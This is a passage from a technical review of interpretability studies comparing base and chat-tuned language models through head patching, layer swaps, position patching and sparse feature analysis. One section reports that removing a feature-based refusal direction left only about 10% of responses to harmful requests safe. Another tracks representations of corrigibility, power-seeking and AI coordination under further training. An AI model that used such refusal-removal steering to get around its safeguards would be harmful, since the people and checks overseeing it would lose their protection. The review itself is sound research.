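The late heads are almost identical in the two models, while the early ones are stronger in the tuned model. Selecting the strongest heads exaggerates the increase in the averages, but the slope probably understates it. The slope of a line fitted in the usual way equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. Dividing the early heads' slope of 1.33 by their correlation of 0.68 gives 1.96, so their effects vary about twice as widely in the tuned model. For the late heads, the ratio is 1.05. Noise could account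 for some of the wider spread, but the way the experimenters selected the heads can't fully explain the doubling.

This is more direct evidence of strengthening than the cultural study, because one group of heads grew stronger while another stayed the same. The main alternative explanation is the chat template. Both models received the wrong answer as a plain statement, "The answer is (B)", but only the tuned model received it inside a template. Perhaps its early heads respond more strongly to anything in a user's turn. Running the tuned model on the base model's plain text would show whether the template explains the difference.

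The comparison also covers only one pair of models. It includes only questions where both versions adopt the wrong answer, so it can't measure how often each version does.

### Moral judgements

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) avoided the template problem by giving plain text to both versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They wrote pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", each followed by "is morally". They measured the model's judgement as the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "right", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. They then copied each head's output from the better phrase to the worse one and measured how much the judgement changed.

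Some prompts move nearly every head's effect up or down together, so Liga and colleagues divided each head's effect by the sum over all heads:

share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effect| over all heads

They then compared the shares in the base and tuned models. The shares correlate at 0.88 to 0.96 in six of the pairs and at 0.78 in Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, two random halves of the data would correlate at 0.94 to 0.99. Tuning therefore largely preserves the overall distribution of shares across heads. Individual heads are less stable. The base model's strongest head stayed among the tuned model's ten strongest in only four of the seven pairs.

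The raw effects can show whether tuning amplified the whole set of heads, but shares can't, because they always add up to 1. On an earlier set of moral phrases, the raw effects fell by 13% to 48% in five of the seven pairs and rose by 13% in Qwen2.5-7B and 20% in Qwen2.5-14B. These falls aren't comparable with the cultural result, which appears to go the other way, because the two are measured on different scales. The moral score is a difference between probabilities, so it shrinks if a tuned model moves probability to words outside the two lists, even when its preference between approval and disapproval is as strong as before. Rescoring the moral prompts as log-odds would show whether the two results really conflict.

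The study also shows how easily an experimenter can label a head too narrowly. Liga and colleagues first picked ten heads per model that seemed specific to morality, because their effects were larger on moral phrases than on neutral ones. On new phrases, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect for phrases about etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence as for moral phrases (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% interval from 0.92 to 1.07). They seem to help with judging things as good or bad in general.

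The heads in the Holi experiment could likewise have a broader function, such as matching people to anything associated with them. Cutting one link still tests whether that function contributes to the Holi decision, but any change tuning made to these heads might have nothing to do with culture. Applying the same cut to pairs like "plumber" and "leaking pipe", in both versions of each model, would help show whether the heads' function extends beyond culture.

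### Heads that name the task

A head can also be present but too weakly active to affect the answer. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the model's output layer to translate each head's output into words, and looked for heads whose words describe the task, which it calls *lexical task heads*. For example, when the tuned Llama-3.1-8B has to name the capital of Japan, one head's output translates into "cities". On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or worked examples.

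Yang and colleagues then gave the model prompts that don't state the task, such as "Japan:", and inserted the heads' average output from prompts that do state it. This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. When a normal prompt failed, the heads were usually less active than in successful prompts, and boosting their activity corrected some failures. Adding worked examples to the prompt also made the heads more active. In 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose with either the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

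A question without worked examples may activate the right heads in a tuned model but not in its base version. An experimenter who tried only that prompt could mistake an inactive head for a missing one. Giving both models several worked examples makes this mistake less likely.

Counting lexical task heads isn't enough either. A head qualifies if a word from a prepared list is among its top ten in at least 10% of prompts, so a base model's head could fall just short of this threshold and still have the same effect on the answer as one that qualifies. Yang and colleagues' 13 models include base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. For these pairs, it is more informative to compare how much performance the heads restore in each version when the experimenter inserts their output into the same prompts.

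## Finding where in the network the difference arises

Switching off the selected heads left most of the Holi effect in place, so tuning may have changed untested parts of the network. Other methods start from the whole difference between the two models and narrow it down by depth, by position in the prompt, and by component. They work because tuning starts from the base model's weights. Layer 12, for example, still has roughly the same function in both versions, so an experimenter can compare the models layer by layer and move states or weights from one to the other.

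### Similarity between whole layers

The quickest method is to run both models on the same texts and measure how similar their hidden states are at each layer. A common measure is *linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA). The base model's states form a matrix X with one row per text, the tuned model's states form a matrix Y, and the experimenter subtracts the average row from each. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

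where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if both models arrange the texts in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other.

CKA can stay high even when tuning removes a piece of information from the hidden states. Suppose each state has two numbers, one for the topic of a text and one for whether a person or an AI wrote it. In the base model, four texts have the states (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). If tuning sets the second number to zero in all four, the states no longer contain any information about authorship, but the CKA between the two models is still 0.99995.

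CKA also tends to be too high when there are few texts and many dimensions. With 238 texts and 4,000 dimensions, two sets of independent random vectors would have a CKA of about 0.94. (Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, which reduces the problem.)

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used about this many texts and dimensions. The models had to judge whether summaries of German textbook chapters came from the books themselves or from ChatGPT, with half from each. At the summary tokens, the CKA between the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus was between 0.97 and 0.999 at every layer. At the last token before the answer, it fell as low as 0.44. Both figures have the same upward bias, so the difference between them is more informative than either alone.

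Averaging over the tokens of the summaries suggests that tuning hardly changed these models, but looking only at the last token shows a large change. The result also depends on the model family. In Gemma 3, tuning noticeably changed even the states for the summaries, especially halfway through the network, where the CKA fell to 0.42.

The choice of measure can also change which layers stand out. According to *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) compared representations of particular tasks and divided a tuned Llama 2 into early layers that the tasks share, transition layers, and refinement layers from layer 16 onward. Zhou instead measures how close each layer is to the model's final prediction, which gives more weight to late layers.

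### When the model settles on a prediction

Zhou gets a prediction from the middle of the network by applying the output layer to the hidden state there. Some versions first apply a small trained correction to the hidden state. The *convergence gap* at a layer is the KL divergence between that layer's prediction and the final one. If the early prediction is 50–50 between two tokens and the final one is 90–10, the gap is 0.51 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

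This measure is sensitive to larger logits. If the early prediction is 50–50 in both models, but the base model ends at 60–40 and the tuned model at 90–10, the gaps are 0.02 and 0.51 nats. Zhou therefore compared token positions where both models ended up about equally confident. Across the pairs, the tuned models' late-layer predictions were still 0.43 nats further from their final predictions than the base models' were. The tuned models' most likely token also changed more often in the later layers than the base models' did.

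Much of this delay depends on the text and its format. In four pairs, Zhou fed both models identical continuations and again matched their final confidence. These are the extra gaps in the tuned model, in nats:

| Who wrote the continuation | Tuned model with chat template | Tuned model on plain text |
|---|---|---|
| The tuned model | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| The base model | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The difference disappears on text that the base model wrote. Zhou cautions that the matching worked less well there, and without matching the tuned models still had the larger gap. But *From Simulation to Enaction* found that tuning changes a model's states most on the model's own output, so the delay may be partly a reaction to assistant-style text.

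Zhou then swapped feed-forward networks between the models in the early, middle or late layers, about 40% of the depth at a time. The figures show how much the gap changed in the last fifth of the layers:

| Layers swapped | Tuned networks put into the base model | Base networks put into the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Late | +0.34 | −0.51 |

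The late networks have the largest effect in both directions. Random changes of matched size raised the gap by only 0.003 nats, so disturbing the late layers isn't enough to cause the delay. But when Zhou repeated the swaps with narrower and wider windows, putting all the late tuned networks into the base model raised the gap by only 0.07, which is not statistically significant. Swapping a window just before the late layers also shortened the delay in the tuned model. Zhou concludes that the late feed-forward networks affect the delay more than the others tested, but are not a self-contained module.

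This test also favours the late layers, because Zhou measured the result in the last fifth of the network. A change in the middle layers could alter *which* answer the model settles on without affecting this measure.

In a case study of the tuned Gemma 3 4B, replacing its late networks with the base model's made its answers to assistant-style prompts worse, and blind judges preferred the intact model's answers 94.7% of the time. Accuracy on 60 multiple-choice knowledge questions fell only from 52% to 48%, so these networks seem to matter more for how the model answers than for what it knows.

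### Whether a late change needs the tuned early layers

If the tuned model's late layers make it act on an association, they may do so with any hidden states, or only with those from its own early layers. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by pairing the early layers of the base or tuned model with the late layers of either, which gives four models.

In this example with invented numbers, the score is the logit of "Indian" minus the logit of "either" in a decision about Holi:

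| Early layers | Late layers | Late change works alone | Late change needs tuned early layers | Change is in the early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Base | Tuned | 1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Tuned | Base | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three columns start at −2 and end at 2, so the unmodified models behave the same way in each column. The first two columns also match if we keep the tuned early layers and replace only the late ones, because the tuned late layers add 3 in both. These columns differ only when the early layers come from the base model. The tuned late layers then add 3 in the first column and 0.5 in the second. The *interaction* is the effect of the tuned late layers after tuned early layers minus their effect after base early layers. It is 0 in the first column and 2.5 in the second.

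*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) used this design on five pairs of base and tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Both models in a pair continued the same plain prompt until they ranked different next tokens highest. The score was the logit of the tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. With the split at about 60% of the depth, replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones raised the score by 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model and by 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. The interaction, which is the difference between these two increases, was positive in all five pairs.

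Some late changes work without the early ones. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on mathematics, the late layers added 3.43 on mathematics prompts when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own. Across seven tuned versions of the same Llama model, the interaction on a common set of prompts ranged from −0.54 to 2.20, so we can't assume that every late change depends on earlier ones.

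Part of a positive interaction can come from larger logits. Suppose the tuned late layers double the score the base late layers would give, then add 4. If the base late layers give −2 after base early layers and −1 after tuned ones, the tuned late layers give 0 and 2. The tuned late layers therefore raise the score by 2 after base early layers and by 3 after tuned ones. This is an interaction of 1, even though they apply the same rule to both inputs.

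Zhou's rank results also show a smaller dependence. On average, the tuned late layers improved the rank of the tuned model's token by a factor of 1.7 after base early layers and 2.0 after tuned ones. A token already near the top has little room to rise, so this comparison probably understates the dependence. The tuned late layers made the token the most probable in 22% of cases after base early layers and in 51% after tuned ones.

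### Same answers, different computation

Zhou also tested whether models that learn the same answers can differ in how their late layers depend on earlier ones. Zhou fine-tuned two versions of each base model to give short answers in one of four formats, such as JSON or with the letters reversed. One version got the format request in ordinary language, while the other got a meaningless code for each format, such as "::DAX::". The problems, target answers and training settings were identical, and both versions used the requested format on at least 99.8% of new problems.

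| Model and training run | Interaction, ordinary request | Interaction, code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 |

The codes raised the interaction in all six runs. We would expect this if the base model's early layers already detect a request for JSON but have never linked anything to "::DAX::". Most of the interactions in Llama are negative, so the late change was more effective there after the base model's early layers. The difference between the two columns is therefore consistent, but the sign of any single interaction may depend on the model.

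The size of the difference also depends on the token that the target is compared with. Zhou changed this token after noticing that the first choice rarely matched between the two versions. When the target's logit was used alone, the average difference fell from 5.56 to 2.15 in Qwen, with an interval that almost reaches zero, and stayed at about 4 in Llama.

The association between Holi and India is probably more like the ordinary request than the code, because the base model has already learned it. If so, changing the late layers might be enough to make the association affect the model's output. This extrapolates from only four output formats, but combining layers from the models in the Holi experiment would test it directly.

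### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock's study comes closest to separating what a model represents from how it uses it, because it traces one judgement through both the layers and the positions of the prompt. It covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions. Each prompt contained a German text, asked whether a person or an AI had written it, and ended with "Antwort:" ("Answer:"). Both versions got the same plain prompt, with the two options in both orders. The score for each text was

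log P("KI") − log P("Mensch")

where "KI" is German for AI and "Mensch" for human. From these scores, Laubrock calculated a *sensitivity*, written d′:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts a probability into the matching point on a normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUC of 0.36 gives −0.5, meaning the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like. d′ depends only on how the scores order the texts, so larger logits or a general bias toward answering "human" can't change it.

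Simple word statistics and probes both separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers were often no better than chance. Tuning lowered the sensitivity by 0.34 on average and reduced it in 14 of 18 comparisons. Most models gave the same answer to nearly every text, so these figures reflect small differences in preference that a user would rarely notice.

To locate the change, Laubrock combined the layers of base and tuned versions of Apertus and OLMo 2. The tuned versions came straight from supervised fine-tuning. These are the sensitivities for Apertus on the textbook summaries, with the split after layer 8 of 32:

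| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Tuned early layers | −0.50 | −0.04 |

The first eight layers largely determine the result. Replacing them with tuned layers lowers the sensitivity by 0.93 or 0.63, while replacing the late layers raises it slightly in both rows. In OLMo 2, the first six tuned layers alone lowered the base model's sensitivity from −0.12 to −0.48, about the level of the fully tuned model (−0.50).

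One of the Apertus combinations is clearly worse than either original model, so these figures warrant some caution. Combining layers can apparently affect the results in itself, at least in judgements close to chance. On short chat messages, the early tuned layers alone also did not reproduce the effect of tuning.

A change in how the model uses information could come from the early layers, because they process the tokens of the question as well as the text, and the question's tokens begin to collect information from the text in the first layer. We therefore can't tell from the depth of a change whether tuning altered the representation of the text or the way the question's tokens collect information from it.

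### Patching by position

To separate the two, Laubrock ran one version on the full prompt, stored its hidden states after a given layer, and copied them into the other version at only some positions. The later layers then processed this mixture. The figures are sensitivities on the textbook summaries after copying at layer 16. For the text of OLMo 2, they are ranges over all 12 layers tested.

| Positions copied | Tuned Apertus, states from base | Base Apertus, states from tuned | Tuned OLMo 2, states from base | Base OLMo 2, states from tuned |
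|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| The text | −0.11 | 0.43 | −0.61 to −0.44 | −0.17 to −0.05 |
| Everything after the text | 0.41 | −0.42 | 0.04 | −0.61 |

Copying the states that come after the text from one version into the other makes each version judge roughly like the other, and in some cases the shift overshoots. Copying the states of the text itself has almost no effect on the judgement. The same holds for the chat messages, on which tuning had improved OLMo 2, so the result doesn't depend on whether tuning helps or harms the judgement.

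From layer 14 onward, the difference in both models lay in the positions after the text. In Apertus, the states of the text carried between about a quarter and two thirds of the difference at most layers from 4 to 12. In OLMo 2, the states of the text carried none of it at any layer, but the instruction before the text carried a third to a half at some earlier layers.

The null result from layer 14 onward is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the positions after the text may already contain all the information from the text that affects the answer. In that case, nothing copied into the text positions would change the answer. A simple control would be to copy in the states of a different text from the same model. If that changed the answer, information would still be flowing from the text positions to the later ones, and the null result would be stronger evidence.

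The result for the lower layers of OLMo 2 is harder to dismiss, because the information can't all have moved to later positions within a few layers. A probe trained on one version also worked almost as well on the other at the text positions, but lost much of its accuracy in the upper layers at the last position. These results make a changed readout the best explanation for authorship in OLMo 2 and part of the explanation in Apertus.

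### Negated statements

Laubrock repeated the experiment with 748 pairs of true and false statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Supervised fine-tuning improved the models' judgements. Their sensitivity rose from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54, the maximum, in Apertus.

The base models may have been following an association between the city and the country. In both base models, a probe trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India," ranked false negated statements above true ones. We would expect this if the probe detects whether the city and country belong together and ignores the word "not". After tuning, the same probe ranked the negated statements correctly. Laubrock didn't check, statement by statement, whether the base models' answers followed this association. If they did, tuning made the models rely on it less, the opposite of the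 pattern the Holi question suggests.

Patching gave a different picture from authorship. The table shows how much of the improvement the tuned model's states transferred to the base model:

| Model | Largest share from the statement's own states | Share from the states after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 82% (layer 12 of 32) | 97% (layer 16) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% (layer 12 of 48) | 100% (layer 20) |
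| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23% (layer 14 of 32) | 96% (layer 10) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% (layer 11 of 34) | 97% (layer 20) |

In OLMo 2, the base model's later layers could use the tuned model's representation of the statement almost as well as the tuned model could. The later layers were therefore already adequate, and tuning improved the representation they receive. This also held when the statement came before the question, so tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement even before the model has processed the question.

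A small share doesn't show that a position is unimportant. In Gemma 3 4B, the tuned statement states transferred at most 19% of the improvement to the base model. But copying the *base* model's statement states into the tuned model at layer 11 lowered its sensitivity from 3.42 to 0.09. The tuned model needs its own states for the statement, although they aren't enough to improve the base model. (Both Gemma base models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False", so their results are less certain.)

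By the middle layers, the states after the statement carry nearly all of the difference in all four models, including OLMo 2, where much of the change began in the statement itself. Someone who patched only at layer 16 or later could therefore easily mistake a changed representation for a changed readout.

The same method would suit the Holi experiment. The heads that link Holi to the Indian person lie in the first 40% of the network and write to the identity tokens. An experimenter could copy the base model's states at those tokens into the tuned model, at several layers from the 40% point onward. If this reduced the association's effect towards the base model's level, tuning probably strengthened the link. If the effect fell only when the experimenter copied the states at the positions after the options, a changed readout would be more likely. The score would have to allow for larger logits,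 as d′ does.

### Task information at the input and the output

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion much like Laubrock's for authorship in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*. They gave Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 models five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or plausible. At each layer, one probe predicted the correct answer from the average hidden state over the input text, and another from the average over the model's output. Base and tuned models had similar amounts of task information in the input states, but the tuned models had substantially more in the output states.

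The output result may be partly circular, though. Once a model has written "yes", its hidden state at that token is bound to contain that word, so a probe will find the correct answer more easily in a model that answers correctly more often. The extra information could therefore be a result of better answers rather than their cause. Probing the last position before the answer, as Laubrock did, avoids the most obvious form of this problem.

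The similar input states don't rule out a change like the one in OLMo 2. A probe trained separately on each model can find the same information even if tuning has moved it to a different direction that later layers can use more easily.

Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention to the instruction. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points when they blocked it only from the input text, and by 58 points, from about 66% to about 8%, when they blocked it from everything after the instruction. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50%, so most of the larger drop must come from answers that were neither. They acknowledge that losing the answer format is part of the effect. The experiment supports the idea that instructions act mainly on the output, but the 58-point drop greatly overstates how much the judgement itself depends on them.

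### Why large weight changes can be unimportant

Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's and looking for the largest changes is not a reliable substitute for these interventions. Feed-forward networks hold most of the weights in these models, so their total change will often be the largest, even when the difference in behaviour comes from elsewhere.

A large change in the weights can even have no effect. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each feed-forward neuron computes two numbers from the hidden state and scales an output vector by their product. If tuning doubled the weights that produce the second number and halved the output vector, all of those weights would change a lot, but the neuron would still produce the same output.

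*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the effect of a change in weights. It first extracts a direction for following an instruction by comparing the tuned model's hidden states on prompts with and without the instruction. It then copies the weights of a single attention head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model, leaving the prompt unchanged. The component's score is the share of the gap between the two models along this direction that is closed by copying its weights.

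Testing millions of neurons this way would take too long, so they estimate most of the scores from

change in alignment ≈ sum over the component's weights of (change in weight × sensitivity)

where alignment is the similarity between the hidden state and the instruction direction, and sensitivity is how fast it changes as the weight changes. With invented numbers for two single weights:

| | Change in weight | Sensitivity | Estimated effect |
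|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Weight B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |

Weight A changed ten times as much as weight B but had a quarter of the effect. Effects can also be negative, so the effects of many large changes may cancel out.

Sun and colleagues describe a sequence in which early components supply information about the instruction, attention heads in the middle layers gather it, and later components turn it into a response. The first step follows partly from their method, which measures alignment at one chosen layer. Changing the weights in later layers cannot affect the state at that layer, so only earlier components can count as sources.

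Weight patching could also show whether tuning strengthened the heads in the Holi experiment. Each model has only two or three of these heads, so an experimenter could copy their tuned weights into the base model and measure how much of the tuned model's larger effect appears. Sun and colleagues copy only the query and output weights of attention heads, because several heads can share the same key and value weights. In a separate condition, the experimenter should copy the key and value weights too, since tuning may have changed how strongly the word "Holi" attracts attention.

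## Finding which training changes the correlations

Copying weights between models shows where tuning made a difference, but not what kind. Tuning might change the links between concepts, so that mentioning Holi activates the concept of Indian identity more strongly than before. Or it might leave that link unchanged but change when the model uses it, for example by activating both concepts in decisions about speakers where the base model activated neither. To tell these apart, we need to know which concepts are active in each model and which training changed them.

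### Listing the features of two models

A *sparse autoencoder*, the tool that the tool-calling researchers used to count features, is a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of a few vectors from a long list:

z = TopK(E(h − b) + c)

h ≈ D z + b

Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. Each column of D is the vector for one *feature*, and z holds the activity of every feature. TopK keeps the k largest activities and sets the others to zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

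An autoencoder trained only on the base model may lack features for concepts that tuning introduced. A *crosscoder* avoids this by training on both models at once. It computes one activity per feature from the two models' hidden states, but learns two vectors for the feature, d_base and d_tuned. Comparing their lengths shows which model uses it:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_tuned‖, ‖d_base‖))

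If both vectors are equally long, Δ is 0.5. If the base model's vector has zero length, Δ is 1, and tuning appears to have created the feature.

### "New" features that the base model already has

Many of these apparently new features are errors, according to Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*. The cause is the loss that the standard crosscoder minimises:

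loss = ½ (base error)² + ½ (tuned error)² + μ × sum over features of activity × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

The last term keeps most features inactive, but it also penalises long vectors. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1, and a perfect reconstruction needs a vector of length 1 in the tuned model and 0.3 in the base model. If μ = 0.4 (all these numbers are invented), the loss is lowest when the lengths are 0.6 and 0. In the crosscoder, the feature then appears to exist only in the tuned model, although the base model has it at 30% of the strength. Minder and Dumas call this *complete shrinkage*.

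The other error, *latent decoupling*, can hide rewiring. For example, both models might have the same feature for danger and activate it on threats, while only the base model activates it on crime reports and only the tuned model activates it on requests for bomb-making instructions. A good crosscoder would learn a shared feature for the threats. But two separate features, one for each model, give the same loss, because the penalty on a threat is 1 + 1 either way. The crosscoder may therefore report a new danger feature when the tuned model has only started using the old one on different inputs.

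To detect both errors, Minder and Dumas calculated how much of each supposedly new feature was present in the base model's states, both in the part the crosscoder had reconstructed and in the part it had missed. In Gemma-2-2B, most of the standard crosscoder's "new" features failed this test.

They then trained a crosscoder that has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest activations, an average of k per text. When a text contains a threat, a danger feature shared by both models uses one of these places, while a separate feature for each model would use two, so this version favours sharing. It produced more features that passed the test. Some respond to false information, some to personal questions, and several to different reasons for refusing. Adding these features to the base model's states also brought its predictions closer to the tuned model's.

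So tuning seems to create some features, at least in this one small model. But some of them respond to the chat template's special tokens, which there was little reason for the base model to represent, so these features may reflect the format more than any new concept.

### Old features in new contexts

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, then used them on the tuned versions. Switching from ordinary web text to chat text raised the share of variation that the autoencoders failed to explain by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the tuned one added only 2–3%. Hardly anything changed in Qwen, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in its pretraining data,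 much as Xu did for steering.

An autoencoder would also transfer well if tuning had hardly changed the hidden states. The researchers therefore looked at tokens where the two models' states had a cosine below 0.9, which were 13–17% of all tokens, depending on depth. For each one they compared the active features:

overlap = number active in both models / number active in either

If two models each have 100 active features and share 40, the overlap is 40 out of 160 distinct features, or 0.25. The measured values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since the autoencoder still reconstructed these states fairly well, the researchers conclude that the tuned models use a different selection from the same set of features.

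Two things weaken this conclusion. First, TopK can swap many features after a small change, because a feature just above the cutoff may fall just below it. We would need to compare the overlap with the overlap after a random change of the same size. Second, the squared reconstruction error on these tokens was 30–70% as large as the squared distance between the two models' states, and new concepts could make up part of that error.

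The refusal experiment is stronger because it includes an intervention. For each version of Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features appeared on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the tuned model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and either removed this approximation from the tuned model's hidden states or added it to them.

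| Features chosen by their activity in | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |
| The tuned model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |

Before the removal, all the responses to harmful requests were safe. The features in the lower row come from an autoencoder that was not trained on the tuned model, yet they control much of its refusal. Fitting them to the refusal direction gave them an advantage, but the base model's features had the same advantage and mostly failed. A cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained. Only the tuned model was given its requests in a chat template, so the format may account for some of the difference between the lists.

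This agrees with Du and colleagues, who moved refusal directions between models and found that tuning mainly strengthened the step from a harmful request to the refusal direction. It also shows that "rewiring" and "changed use" overlap. If features for harm and refusal both exist before tuning but only become active together afterwards, tuning has correlated their activities across prompts without adding a concept, and possibly without changing the angle between their vectors. To test whether this happened to Holi and Indian identity, an experimenter could measure how strongly the two features' activities correlate in each model, on the same knowledge questions and decisions.

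### How a small angle can matter

A comparison of whole hidden states can miss changes like these. For *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and compared their hidden states with the original's. The original was already instruction-tuned, so the differences are effects of further training. The table shows the cosines near the end of the network (layer 22 of 26), where the changes were largest.

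| Training task | Training examples | Cosine of hidden states | Cosine of sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Two states with a cosine of 0.96 still differ appreciably. The angle between them is 16 degrees, and if they are equally long, the difference between them is 28% as long as either.

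The difference can also lie in the direction that determines the answer. Suppose the first number in every hidden state is 10, and the model answers "yes" if the second number is positive and "no" if it is negative. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 but lead to opposite answers. Subtracting the shared (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

This also helps explain why the sparse features changed so much more. The autoencoder subtracts a constant vector before computing the activities, which removes some of what all the states share. It also sets any activity below a threshold to zero, so a tiny change can make a feature disappear. The drop to 0.557 is therefore partly due to the measure, and testing a random push of the same size would show how much.

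Chopra's study shows only that a cosine near 1 is not evidence of unchanged behaviour. Chopra compared the models' hidden states and features but not their answers, so we can't tell from the study whether these small angles changed behaviour.

Chopra also concludes that training a model to refuse affects early layers more than other training does, but there is very little evidence for this. The conclusion is based on 30 features switching on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. Because the method lists ten features for each unusual direction of change, those counts represent just three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

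### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared two ways of further training four tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Both used the same mathematics or programming problems. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on reference solutions. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checked 16 of the model's own answers to each problem, and the training used each answer's score relative to the group's average.

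Neither task involves refusing requests or agreeing with users, so any change in those behaviours is a side effect. Across 60 pairs of a model and a behavioural measure, supervised fine-tuning changed scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points and reinforcement learning by 1.53. Supervised fine-tuning improved scores about as often as it worsened them.

To look inside the models, the researchers chose seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each one they averaged the hidden states over examples with the behaviour (μ₊) and without it (μ₋), at the layer that separated the two groups best. Their measure compares the distance between these averages before and after the further training:

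separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training

A ratio below 1 means the two groups have moved closer together. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ratio for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while the ratios for stereotypes and coordination stayed fairly stable. Reinforcement learning left most ratios close to 1.

If training made every hidden state 10% shorter, all seven ratios would fall to 0.9, even though the groups would be just as easy to tell apart. Dividing each distance by the spread within the groups would correct this.

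Changes in separation went with changes in behaviour. These are the correlations across trained models and checkpoints:

| Concept | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Corrigibility | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
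| Coordination | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 |

Elcock and colleagues suggest two explanations for the negative signs. The more plausible one is that the behavioural score runs the opposite way. The other is that the signs may only mean that a direction points towards the absence of a behaviour, but reversing a direction doesn't change its length, so it can't change the separation ratio either.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because several checkpoints come from the same training run. The correlations could also arise without any causal link between separation and behaviour. If supervised fine-tuning disturbs both and reinforcement learning disturbs neither, the two will be correlated across the pooled models. They did not always change together during supervised fine-tuning. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, moved away from their original level and then partly returned to it, while the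 hidden states kept moving further from where they started.

Most importantly for the Holi question, the study measured how well each concept separates from its absence, not whether two concepts became more closely linked. The researchers already have seven directions per model, which give 21 pairs. Comparing the cosine of each pair before and after each kind of training would show which kind changes the links.

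### Does the KL penalty protect the model?

Developers often add a penalty to the training loss that keeps a model close to its starting point. For supervised fine-tuning it looks like this:

total loss = fine-tuning loss + β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

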